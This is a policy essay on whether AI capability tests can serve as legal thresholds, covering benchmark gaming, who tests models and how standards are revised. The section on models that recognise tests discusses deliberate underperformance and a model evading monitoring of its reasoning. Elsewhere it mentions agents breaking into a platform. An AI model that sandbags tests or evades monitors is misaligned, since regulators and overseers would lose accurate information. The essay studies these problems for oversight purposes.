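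A company could also adjust its model until it scores just below the cut-off. If this really limits a dangerous ability, it may be what legislators wanted. But when a developer picks a model because it scored just below the cut-off, that score is more likely than most to be too low by chance, and a small improvement in tools will raise it above the cut-off. Changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points. Regulators could watch for an unnatural cluster of models just below the cut-off, or increase duties in several small steps so that a company gains less by staying below any one of them.

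#### The Volkswagen case

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

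The emissions test was close to an ideal objective measure, but its fixed pattern made it easy for software to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy between test and road emissions by using portable equipment to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

An AI developer could do something similar by training its model to fail a known test, or by giving testers a weaker model than its customers get. Regulators could respond as the researchers did, by buying access to the model anonymously and comparing its performance with the official results. This works well for ordinary skills such as coding, but less well for dangerous ones, because the public version should refuse to help with them. It can't work at all for a model the company uses only internally.

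US law already prohibited such "defeat devices", regardless of how a car scored in the test. A law on AI could likewise ban companies from making a model perform worse in tests than in use. The ban would need an exception for companies that remove a dangerous ability altogether.

### Real and cosmetic reductions

Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model in October 2026. The company was about to publish the model's weights, which it could not recall once people had downloaded them. It had noticed that this ability rose steadily during post-training, and traced the rise to security-related material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier describes how Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

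Moonshot then measured the difference with its own test, in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the gain since Kimi K3. With a cut-off of 85%, though, the cuts would have freed Moonshot from any duties, while DeepSeek would have had them.

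Moonshot's test allowed three attempts at each task. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that solves 81% in three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time on each attempt (1 − 0.19^(1/3)). With five attempts it would solve 94%, more than the uncut version did with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but a patient attacker could probably recover some of what Moonshot removed.

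A lower score reflects a real reduction in capability only if people can't restore the ability with reasonable effort. By that test, removing training material is better than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The cuts also seem to have been well targeted, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

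But someone with the weights could train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot took out. Testers could measure how much this matters by doing that training themselves, on a fixed budget, and repeating the test. If $10,000 of training brought the score back to 90%, the cuts would have made little difference to a determined attacker. The cuts would have kept the capability from nearly everyone if reaching that score took $10 million.

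Maier points out that outsiders can't check Moonshot's comparison because the company used an internal benchmark. Outsiders can run other hacking tests on the released model, but they don't have the version without the reduction to compare it with. Even so, Moonshot published the size of the reduction and the high score that remained, and other developers could be asked to do the same.

### Models that recognise a test

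An AI model may behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote their software to do so. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later that year, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be being tested.

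The 13% is a minimum, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. More recent models seem to notice more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of recognising tests in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz thinks was already highly aware of them.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it, and might even try harder. The evidence that current models hide dangerous abilities in official tests is much weaker than the evidence that they recognise tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biology tests, but the drop could easily be sampling error. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have held back, but says the worry comes more from a general concern about underperformance than from the scores.

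If a model did hold back on a test, it could score below a legal threshold that it would otherwise pass. A model that can solve 60% of the tasks but deliberately fails a quarter of those would score 45%. If the threshold were 50%, its developer would escape the duty. Using ten times as many questions would not correct the score if the model kept failing the same share of the tasks it can solve.

Testers have several partial remedies. They can make tests look more like ordinary use, but this gets harder as models get better at telling the two apart. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Vanschoren recommends supplementing benchmarks with attacks by human experts and continued monitoring after release, because a fixed benchmark can miss complex dangers. Both cost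 more than a benchmark, and their results are harder to reduce to a number a court could apply.

Testers can also look for scores that don't fit a model's general ability. Under the item response theory formula, a model with a general ability of 1.93 should score about 47% on a hacking test with a = 2 and b = 2. If it scores 15%, it may be deliberately underperforming, or its developer may have trained it to fail. The developer may also have honestly removed the hacking material, as Moonshot did.

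A little further training can help testers tell these cases apart. A model's score may jump after only a few examples if it already has the ability, and should improve more slowly if it doesn't. But a model could resist the training, and a capable model that lacks the ability might learn it quickly. Testers also need the developer's permission to retrain a closed model.

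## Who tests, who decides and how the standard is revised

A developer can also refuse to let outsiders test a model at all. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, according to Martino Lena, although a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but Anthropic could have decided either one differently. If legal duties depend on a capability finding, the law has to specify who can test a model without the developer's consent and whose finding counts.

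### Companies that test their own models

SB 53 leaves the testing to the company, which has the advantage of having every version of the model, including the one without safeguards, and usually knows how to get the best performance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims.

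Arrangements for checking developers' claims are less developed than those for relying on them. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. That includes the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

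Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed their own frameworks. The auditor would catch a company that skipped its tests, but not one that set its biological threshold far too high and then followed it.

### Verifiers that choose their own benchmarks

The U.S. House of Representatives bill goes further for very large developers. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill specifies no benchmarks, so an organisation applying for a licence would propose its own, along with metrics, methods and a way to keep them all up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate.

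A verifier can lose its licence if advances in technology make its methods obsolete. Suppose a verifier relies on a hacking test that the best models pass half the time in January and almost always by October. It has to replace the test or risk losing its licence, and it may be able to replace it without waiting for Congress or a new federal rule. But its plan would have to allow the change, because departing seriously from the plan is another ground for losing the licence.

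The drawback is that two verifiers can use different tests for the same danger, and the developer chooses which one to hire. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and each has a 30% chance of approving Company A's precautions. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one would approve is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). Real verifiers would agree more often than independent ones, which would lower that figure. Company A also might not know which verifier was lenient, but it could find out from their past decisions.

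The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has approved lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. It is otherwise almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, so its main risk is losing the licence. A verifier that is too strict keeps its licence but may struggle to find clients.

A developer would have to give verifiers unredacted records and let them question staff and examine systems. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and within seven days if they decided that new capabilities had overturned an earlier finding. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to try to reproduce the results. But if a second verifier used its own benchmarks and reached a different answer, officials would have to work out whether the first had made a mistake or had just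 used a different test.

A verifier's finding would not by itself bind the developer. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done, or intended to do, about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for skipping these steps. It sets no fine for rejecting the recommendations, though the Under Secretary could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

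#### Finding enough independent people

In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed laws that create a framework for verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) says evaluators audit AI systems for the companies that create them, and lists conflicts of interest among the problems California is trying to solve. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking for standards for their field.

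The pool of experts is small, and people in it move between employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. If officials read that requirement strictly, they might exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

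The bill allows for a shortage of verifiers by giving very large developers up to a year to hire one, starting when the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. Congress's audit office would then report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

### Evaluators inside the company

Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to the larger developers, so a company could not choose a lenient one. This follows Newsom's November recommendations, which called for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the California Department of Justice is co-sponsoring the bill, which is rare.

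An evaluator embedded in a company can notice things that a visiting tester would miss. If the developer runs a hacking test 20 times and reports only the lowest score, the evaluator could find the other 19 runs in the company's logs. The evaluator could also examine a model that the company uses only for its own research, and compare a model before and after the company claims to have removed a dangerous ability.

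Evaluators who work inside an AI company can become too deferential to it. US bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company worked.

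Embedded evaluation would be cheap for the largest companies. Suppose, for illustration, that each company gets five evaluators who each cost $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million in total. That is 2.5% of annual frontier research spending at a company that spends $100 million, the level at which AB 1's strictest requirements begin, and 0.025% at one that spends $10 billion.

The consequences of an evaluator's finding are less clear. AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the agency could use them to contain a safety incident or to disclose information about one. But there may be no incident to contain if an evaluator finds that Model A can break into protected networks and nobody has yet used it to do so.

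Congress could also block the arrangement before it starts. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including outside auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the state laws this clause targets. But the bill's sponsors are running out of time, because it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins, which Newsweek notes will be on 3 January. They would then have to introduce it again.

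### Regulators that run their own tests

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from a company, run its own evaluation of a model and request corrective measures. Article 92 of the AI Act allows an evaluation if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

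Access does not give the AI Office a standard to test against. Martino Lena points out that companies still partly define compliance and safety by their own criteria, because the code of practice most of them follow leaves many of these choices to them. An AI Office tester could rerun Company A's biology tests perfectly and still have only Company A's definition of a bad result. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would improve access further but would not provide an independent standard.

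The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, has no comparable powers. CAISI, which tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, can test any model whose weights are public, but for closed models it depends on agreements with the developers.

CAISI's future is uncertain. An earlier draft of the federal legislation would have given it much of the responsibility for frontier AI, provided $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government rates. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI and would give those duties to the new Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The bill specifies no budget. By July 2026, CAISI had also lost two prominent staff members, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

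| Who tests | Access | Independence | Cost | How the developer can contest a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (SB 53) | Complete | None | Company pays | It makes the finding itself |
| Licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act) | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Licence conditions, but the company picks the verifier | Company pays | Written reply; a hearing and then a court if an order follows |
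| Embedded evaluator (AB 1) | Continuous, from inside | State assigns the evaluator | Year-round staff for each large company | State courts can generally review an agency's orders |
| EU AI Office | Documents, model and source code on demand | Public body | Public money and the company's staff time | Hearing before a fine, then the Court of Justice |
| CAISI | For closed models, whatever the company agrees to | Public body that relies on companies' goodwill | Public money | There is nothing binding to contest |

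### Contesting an order to stop

The right to contest matters most when an official wants to shut a model down. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

Suppose that on 1 March the Secretary serves Company A with a provisional order suspending Model A. Company A has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order lapses by 15 April at the latest. If the Secretary issues a final order that day, it lasts until 14 July, and renewing it requires a new finding.

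For those first 45 days, no court could review the technical finding. The Secretary could also choose the officer who conducts the hearing. After a final order, Company A could go to the federal district court in Washington, but the judges could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so a slightly better argument from the company's own experts would not be enough.

This is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but the bill gives the Secretary a poor incentive. Officials must apply any methods the Secretary has published that bear on the finding and attach the results to the final order, but if there are none, they have nothing to apply. A Secretary who wants more discretion therefore has a reason never to publish a standard test. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing one.

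The Secretary could not use this power against Company B, because Model B is below the bill's compute threshold. The model would be exempt even if a government laboratory had observed it breaking into a bank's computer systems.

### Why the supercomputer limit failed

A standard also has to keep up with the technology, and the United States has failed at this before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) a machine could perform. Officials could calculate this figure from a computer's specifications, so there were no disputes about elicitation. The measure was close to an ideal objective one, but it still went out of date as ordinary commercial computers kept reaching the limit. LawAI recounts that the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly to avoid harming the American computer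 industry.

The limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 by early 2002. That is growth of about 1.7-fold a year, which is slow compared with the 5-fold yearly growth in training compute for leading language models. Congress added to the delay by requiring 180 days' notice before a new limit took effect, but later cut this to 60 days.

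Raising the limit eventually stopped working. Buyers could link many ordinary machines, each below the limit, into a cluster as powerful as a supercomputer, and MTOPS was a poor measure of such clusters. Officials switched to a different measure in 2006. By then, in LawAI's judgement, the controls had been "ineffective at best" for several years.

Compute thresholds for AI could fail in the same two ways, as the number could become outdated and developers could then find other sources of capability. But a regulator worried about a fixed level of dangerous capability needs to lower a compute threshold as training gets more efficient. Export officials only ever needed to raise their limit, since there was little point in restricting a computer that anyone could buy.

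### How officials can change the thresholds now

The EU has the most flexible procedure. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislature gave it. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way, so it could change what the EU measures as well as the threshold. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

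California's Department of Technology must review three definitions in SB 53 each year and report to the legislature by 1 January, starting in 2027, on whether and how to update them. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists them as "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The National Law Review expects the law's scope to change as a result, but the department can only make recommendations, and the legislature has to pass a bill to act on them. The definitions determine only which companies the law covers, so the review would not require anyone to check whether a company had set its biological threshold too high. Legislators may also act before the department reports, since Bauer-Kahan proposed a new compute threshold 25 days before the first report was due.

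Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the federal thresholds at least every two years, taking account of gains in training efficiency, and could raise them but not lower them. If officials concluded in 2029 that many models trained with 10^25 FLOP were dangerous, they would have to publish a finding that no increase was warranted and leave the threshold at 10^26 unless Congress changed it.

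Only the EU's procedure extends to measures of capability. The *California AI Worker Protection Act* (2026), a ballot initiative proposed in December 2025 and amended the next month, would go further by having a commission set a "Frontier Capability Threshold" through regulation, using objective and measurable criteria. The bill behind California's new verification framework also once had a commission in its title. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, names the commission as the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission.

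### What limits a US agency

If Congress let a federal agency define a dangerous level of hacking ability, the agency would normally have to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 days before it took effect. LawAI estimates that going from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years. For economically important rules, a White House review typically adds several more months.

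If the whole process takes a year, and the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that length will grow about tenfold (2^(12/3.6)) before the rule applies. A test built around eight-hour tasks, because the best models fail half of them, would be far too easy for the best models by the time it took effect. Agencies can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress could also set deadlines or shorten the comment period. Either approach would reduce the delay but give companies and outside experts less chance to find mistakes in the test.

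A company can challenge the agency's final rule in court. Until 2024, the *Chevron* deference doctrine required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

LawAI illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the department's definition. A court today might instead choose whichever definition it found more faithful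 to the statute.

"Dangerous capability" is much vaguer than "small electric motor". A law might require safeguards on any model "capable of breaking into protected networks", and an agency rule might define this as solving 60 of 100 named tasks. If a model solved 61, its developer could argue that the tasks were too easy to show that it could break into protected networks. Before 2024, the agency would only have had to show that its definition was reasonable. Now it would have to persuade the judge that the definition fits the law, unless Congress clearly gave it the power to define the term.

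*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of laws, and courts still generally defer to an agency's findings of fact. The agency could therefore defend the score of 61 more easily than the pass mark of 60, so Congress has good reason to state explicitly that the agency may define capability and choose the tests. The wording needs care, because the power to update a compute threshold might not include the power to replace it with something else. A very broad grant of power is also risky, because the Supreme Court has become more sceptical of laws that leave major policy decisions to agencies.

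The FRONTIER Act could run into this difficulty. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, and each framework would have to identify the thresholds the developer uses. If the Under Secretary required every framework to use the same hacking threshold, Company A could object that the bill requires developers to choose their own. A court would have to decide, and Company A would have a fairly strong case.

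### What standards bodies have published

Legislators often leave technical details to standards bodies, which can revise a standard without a new law. The FRONTIER Act would have developers draw on widely accepted national and international practices, and California's annual review must consider similar standards. But these bodies have produced little that a regulator could use as a threshold for AI capability.

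In 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor can use it to check whether Company A has a process for assessing risk, but not whether Model A can make a weapon. ISO and IEC have also published documents on testing AI systems. One covers measuring how accurately a model sorts items into categories, which does not show whether the model can carry out a cyberattack.

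A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards to support the AI Act, but it missed its original 2025 deadline. The standards mainly cover AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models rely on the code of practice instead.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, has come closest. It has drafted guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models, and in January 2026 it released a draft on how to run automated benchmarks and report the results. If testers followed the benchmarking draft, their scores would be easier to compare, which would help with disputes over harnesses and refusals. But the draft contains no pass mark, so a regulator would still have to decide which scores are too high.

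In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, blamed the AI safety field for failing to supply technical standards that lawmakers could use. The published standards largely support his claim that usable ones are lacking, but it is harder to say who is to blame. Safety researchers have developed uplift trials and time horizons, but developers control access to the most capable models and often keep the most informative results private. Researchers also can't settle how much help with a weapon is too much. Legislators have to decide that, and most have left the decision to the companies.

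Yo Shavit, who has worked on policy at OpenAI, defended compute limits in the same dispute as a way to protect smaller models. This is a strong argument while capability tests are expensive and unsettled. But a compute limit protects every model below it, including any that are dangerous. As training gets more efficient, a limit that isn't lowered will protect small models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

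## What an objective standard of capability would have to satisfy

Since no standards body has published a threshold for dangerous capability, a regulator would have to judge competing proposals for itself. Heim and Koessler offer a starting point by listing six features that make compute a good metric. Compute tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent and rises with a developer's costs. Developers can also estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They judge capability evaluations to be better than compute at tracking risk, about equal at tracking costs, and worse on the other four features.

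A legal standard of capability needs these features and four more: a minimum level of elicitation, a defensible cut-off, a way to replace old tests without changing the cut-off, and a way to contest a result. A regulator could check a proposed standard against these criteria before relying on it.

### Predicting the ability that matters

A test is valid if its score is good evidence of the ability people want to know about. In Recital 111 of the AI Act, the European Union asks for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated risk, but doesn't specify how strong they must be.

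Many benchmarks come with little evidence of validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presenting these benchmarks gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

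Combining benchmarks can create a different problem. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that a general ability extracted from many benchmark scores is often largely a proxy for model size. This criticism covers the method that Hobbhahn and colleagues used to get their weights. If it also applies to their index, testing every model would give a regulator little more than a rough ranking by size. However, Kearns used results from a leaderboard of open models, and size may explain less about the capabilities of today's frontier models, which depend more on post-training.

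A regulator could check a measure's validity by taking models that its designers had not used, testing each one directly for the dangerous ability, and counting how many dangerous models the measure misses and how many harmless ones it includes. Suppose 10 of 40 models can break into a protected network. A compute threshold covers six of them and 12 harmless models, while a proposed index covers nine of them and six harmless models, so the index is better on both counts. If the index had included 20 harmless models, legislators would have to decide whether covering three more dangerous models was worth the burden on eight more harmless ones.

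### Getting the same result twice

A measure is reliable if two teams that test the same models without consulting each other get the same result within a stated margin. Even one team can struggle to repeat its own result. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tasks in the same configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the legal cut-off were 70%, a single run would have a roughly even chance of reaching it.

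Repetition helps. If two teams each average n runs, their results should differ by less than

1.96 × 5.4 × √(2/n) points

about 95% of the time. That is 15 points with one run each, 5 points with nine and 3 points with 25, as long as both teams use the same set-up.

Some of the variation came from the AI model that marked the answers, which wrote new criteria for every run. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. Wherever possible, a regulator could use ordinary software to check the outcome, such as whether the tested model retrieved a particular file from the protected network.

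Capability evaluations can be highly reliable. *DERELAB* (2026) tested eight models on 20 random draws of logic problems, and about 95% of the variation in scores was consistent across draws. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding evaluation five times and found that the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, although the model's results on 16 of the 32 test cases varied between pass and fail. A law could reasonably rely on an overall score this stable, but not on the result of a single test case.

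Both teams also have to report the same statistic. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recommends reporting both the chance that a model succeeds at least once in several attempts and the chance that it succeeds every time. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, those figures are 99% and 8% over five attempts. The first matters more for a cyberattack, and the second for whether a model can replace a researcher.

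Expert judgement can also be unreliable, even when experts use a shared questionnaire. When two experts in the review by Bean and colleagues used one to assess the same published paper, their agreement score was 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between reproducing numbers and reproducing the conclusion drawn from them. The conclusion matters more in law. If a developer's duties depend on whether a model scores above 50, teams that report 62 and 71 agree about those duties, while teams that report 49 and 51 do not.

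### How hard testers must try

Hobbhahn and colleagues would set a minimum level of elicitation by prescribing the procedure. Testers would have to give the model at least a command line, Python and a file editor for tasks in which it acts on a computer. If the regulator got a substantially better score with the methods the company said it had used, the regulator's score would count. This rule would discourage careless testing, but would not help if the prescribed methods were weak. They did not require the best possible performance because they wanted only to compare models, but a law about dangerous abilities should probably require more.

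The check is to give an independent team a fixed budget, such as $50,000 and two weeks, to raise the score using any method available to an ordinary customer. If the team raises it by more than five points, the minimum is too low. The first ARC-AGI-3 setup for GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed this check badly. Passing the check would not prove that a model lacked an ability, because someone might still find a better technique.

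### A cut-off that follows from harm

A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a round number, and a threshold based on GPT-4o depends on which model the regulator picks. Neither comes with a reason why stricter duties should start there. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most risks vary continuously, so there may be no natural threshold. A regulator can still justify one by comparing the cost of safeguards with the harm they prevent.

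Suppose safeguards cost $40 million and would halve the chance, p, of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. Counting only money, they are worthwhile if

0.5 × p × $1 billion > $40 million, or p > 8%.

The cut-off should then be the test score at which the chance of an attack reaches 8%. If the attack would cost $10 billion, the cut-off should be the lower score at which the chance reaches 0.8%.

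The regulator could check this calculation by publishing it and asking outside experts to repeat it with their own estimates. If their cut-offs differed widely, the evidence would not yet support a precise one. They probably would differ widely today, because work on predicting who would attack and how is still at an early stage, according to *The Closing Window*. Even then, publishing the calculation would show which assumptions the cut-off depended on.

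### Advance notice and secret questions

Developers should be able to tell in advance whether a duty will apply. One could check this by asking several developers, before training, whether their next model will cross the threshold, and later counting how many were right. A compute threshold should pass this check easily. A capability threshold probably would not, but it might pass a weaker version in which developers predict the result after training and before the official test.

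A regulator could check whether a standard resists gaming by paying a team to lower a model's score without reducing its ability, and using a different test to confirm that the ability remains. The standard passes if the team fails or the regulator detects the manipulation.

These two criteria conflict. A developer that can see every question can tell whether the duties apply to it, but it can also train its model to fail the questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a formal model of how benchmarks lose their value. It concludes that publishing the questions lets developers tailor their models to the test, while publishing the procedures makes the test's designers accountable. Esposito and Zhang would keep current questions secret but disclose who runs the benchmark, how it chooses question writers, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old questions.

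This is a good compromise, but it leaves developers with some uncertainty. If Model B scores 47 on the public questions and the cut-off is 50, Company B can't be sure how the model will score on the secret ones. The regulator could help by publishing earlier models' scores on both sets.

Esposito and Zhang also expect companies to lobby over which abilities a benchmark covers. They assume that companies want high scores, but under a capability-based duty, a company might lobby for tests that its model fails.

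### Replacing tests without moving the line

In the same formal model, a benchmark loses a share δ of its validity, V, in each period, and new questions add an amount A:

next period's V = (1 − δ)V + A.

If δ and A stay constant, validity settles at A/δ. If faster AI progress doubles δ, the regulator has to double A to keep validity the same. Nobody has measured δ, but there is some evidence that renewal gets more expensive. Esposito and Zhang studied a platform that pays professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Workers' pay premium over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

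One can check for continuity by running the old and new tests on the same models and counting how many cross the threshold in either direction. In their four-benchmark example, Hobbhahn and colleagues found that dropping two benchmarks reversed the order of 6% to 10% of model pairs, depending on which two they dropped. A company whose model crossed the threshold only because the tests changed would have good reason to complain.

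Frequent revision keeps a test valid but makes the law less predictable. If the regulator revises the test every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, a developer that starts training a model in January and releases it in August will face a different test from the one it planned for. A legislature could base the developer's duties at launch on the January version and allow a few months to meet any duties the new version adds. This would delay action on dangers that only the new test reveals.

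### Cost and the right to contest

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled employee more than three days. They also suggest testing in stages, so that only stronger models take the more expensive tests. In their illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests.

A regulator could check proportionality by comparing the cost of testing with the cost of training. Suppose it limits testing costs to 1% of training costs. Company A, which spent about $63 million on training, would have a limit of about $630,000. A startup that matched an older frontier model for $3.5 million would have a limit of $35,000. Running six benchmarks nine times each, at $1,000 per benchmark run, would cost $54,000, so repeating the tests enough for a reliable result could cost more than the startup's limit.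 The government could pay the difference, or the law could accept a wider margin of error for small developers.

Developers also need a way to get mistakes corrected, such as the EU's procedure for reassessing a designated model. A regulator could check such a procedure by submitting a result it knows is wrong and timing the correction. If the test questions are secret, an independent examiner could read them and the test logs on the developer's behalf.

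Outside researchers should also be able to contest a result, because a developer such as DeepSeek-R1's would have no reason to contest a mistaken score that exempted its model.

### Six candidates

The marks below are judgements of how well each measure would work as a legal trigger for stricter duties. The first table covers three measures that each give a single number.

| Criterion | Compute threshold | Benchmark index | Time horizon |
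|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Poor: misses much of what post-training adds | Fair: tracks general ability, but can miss one dangerous skill | Fair: tracks long tasks, mostly in software |
| Reliability | Good: simple arithmetic once counting rules exist | Fair: averaging reduces noise, but close cases remain | Poor: very wide intervals for leading models |
| Minimum elicitation | Not needed: nobody tests the model | Fair: easy to prescribe, but may be too low | Fair: testers can fix the tools, but better ones may exist |
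| Harm-based cut-off | Poor: round numbers | Poor: depends on a reference model | Poor: hours of work don't correspond to a level of harm |
| Predictability | Good: known before training | Fair: developers can try public tests before release | Poor: the choice of analysis can change the result |
| Resistance to gaming | Fair: hard to fake, but new methods need less compute | Poor: developers can train models to fail public tests | Fair: secret tasks help, but a model may hold back |
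| Continuity | Fair: same unit, but its meaning drifts | Fair: needs tests that overlap | Good: same unit as tasks get longer |
| Cost | Good: almost free | Good: cheap for most tests | Fair: timing people is slow, but models share the tasks |
| Right to contest | Good: records can settle it | Fair: secret questions need an examiner | Fair: others can rerun it, but may analyse it differently |

The other three rely more on people or combine several measures.

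| Criterion | Uplift trial | Expert panel | Compute filter, then capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Good: measures what people can do with the model | Fair: can use any evidence, but may misread it | Fair: better than compute alone, but misses models below the filter |
| Reliability | Poor: few participants | Poor: experts disagree on the same evidence | Fair: firm first stage, noisier second |
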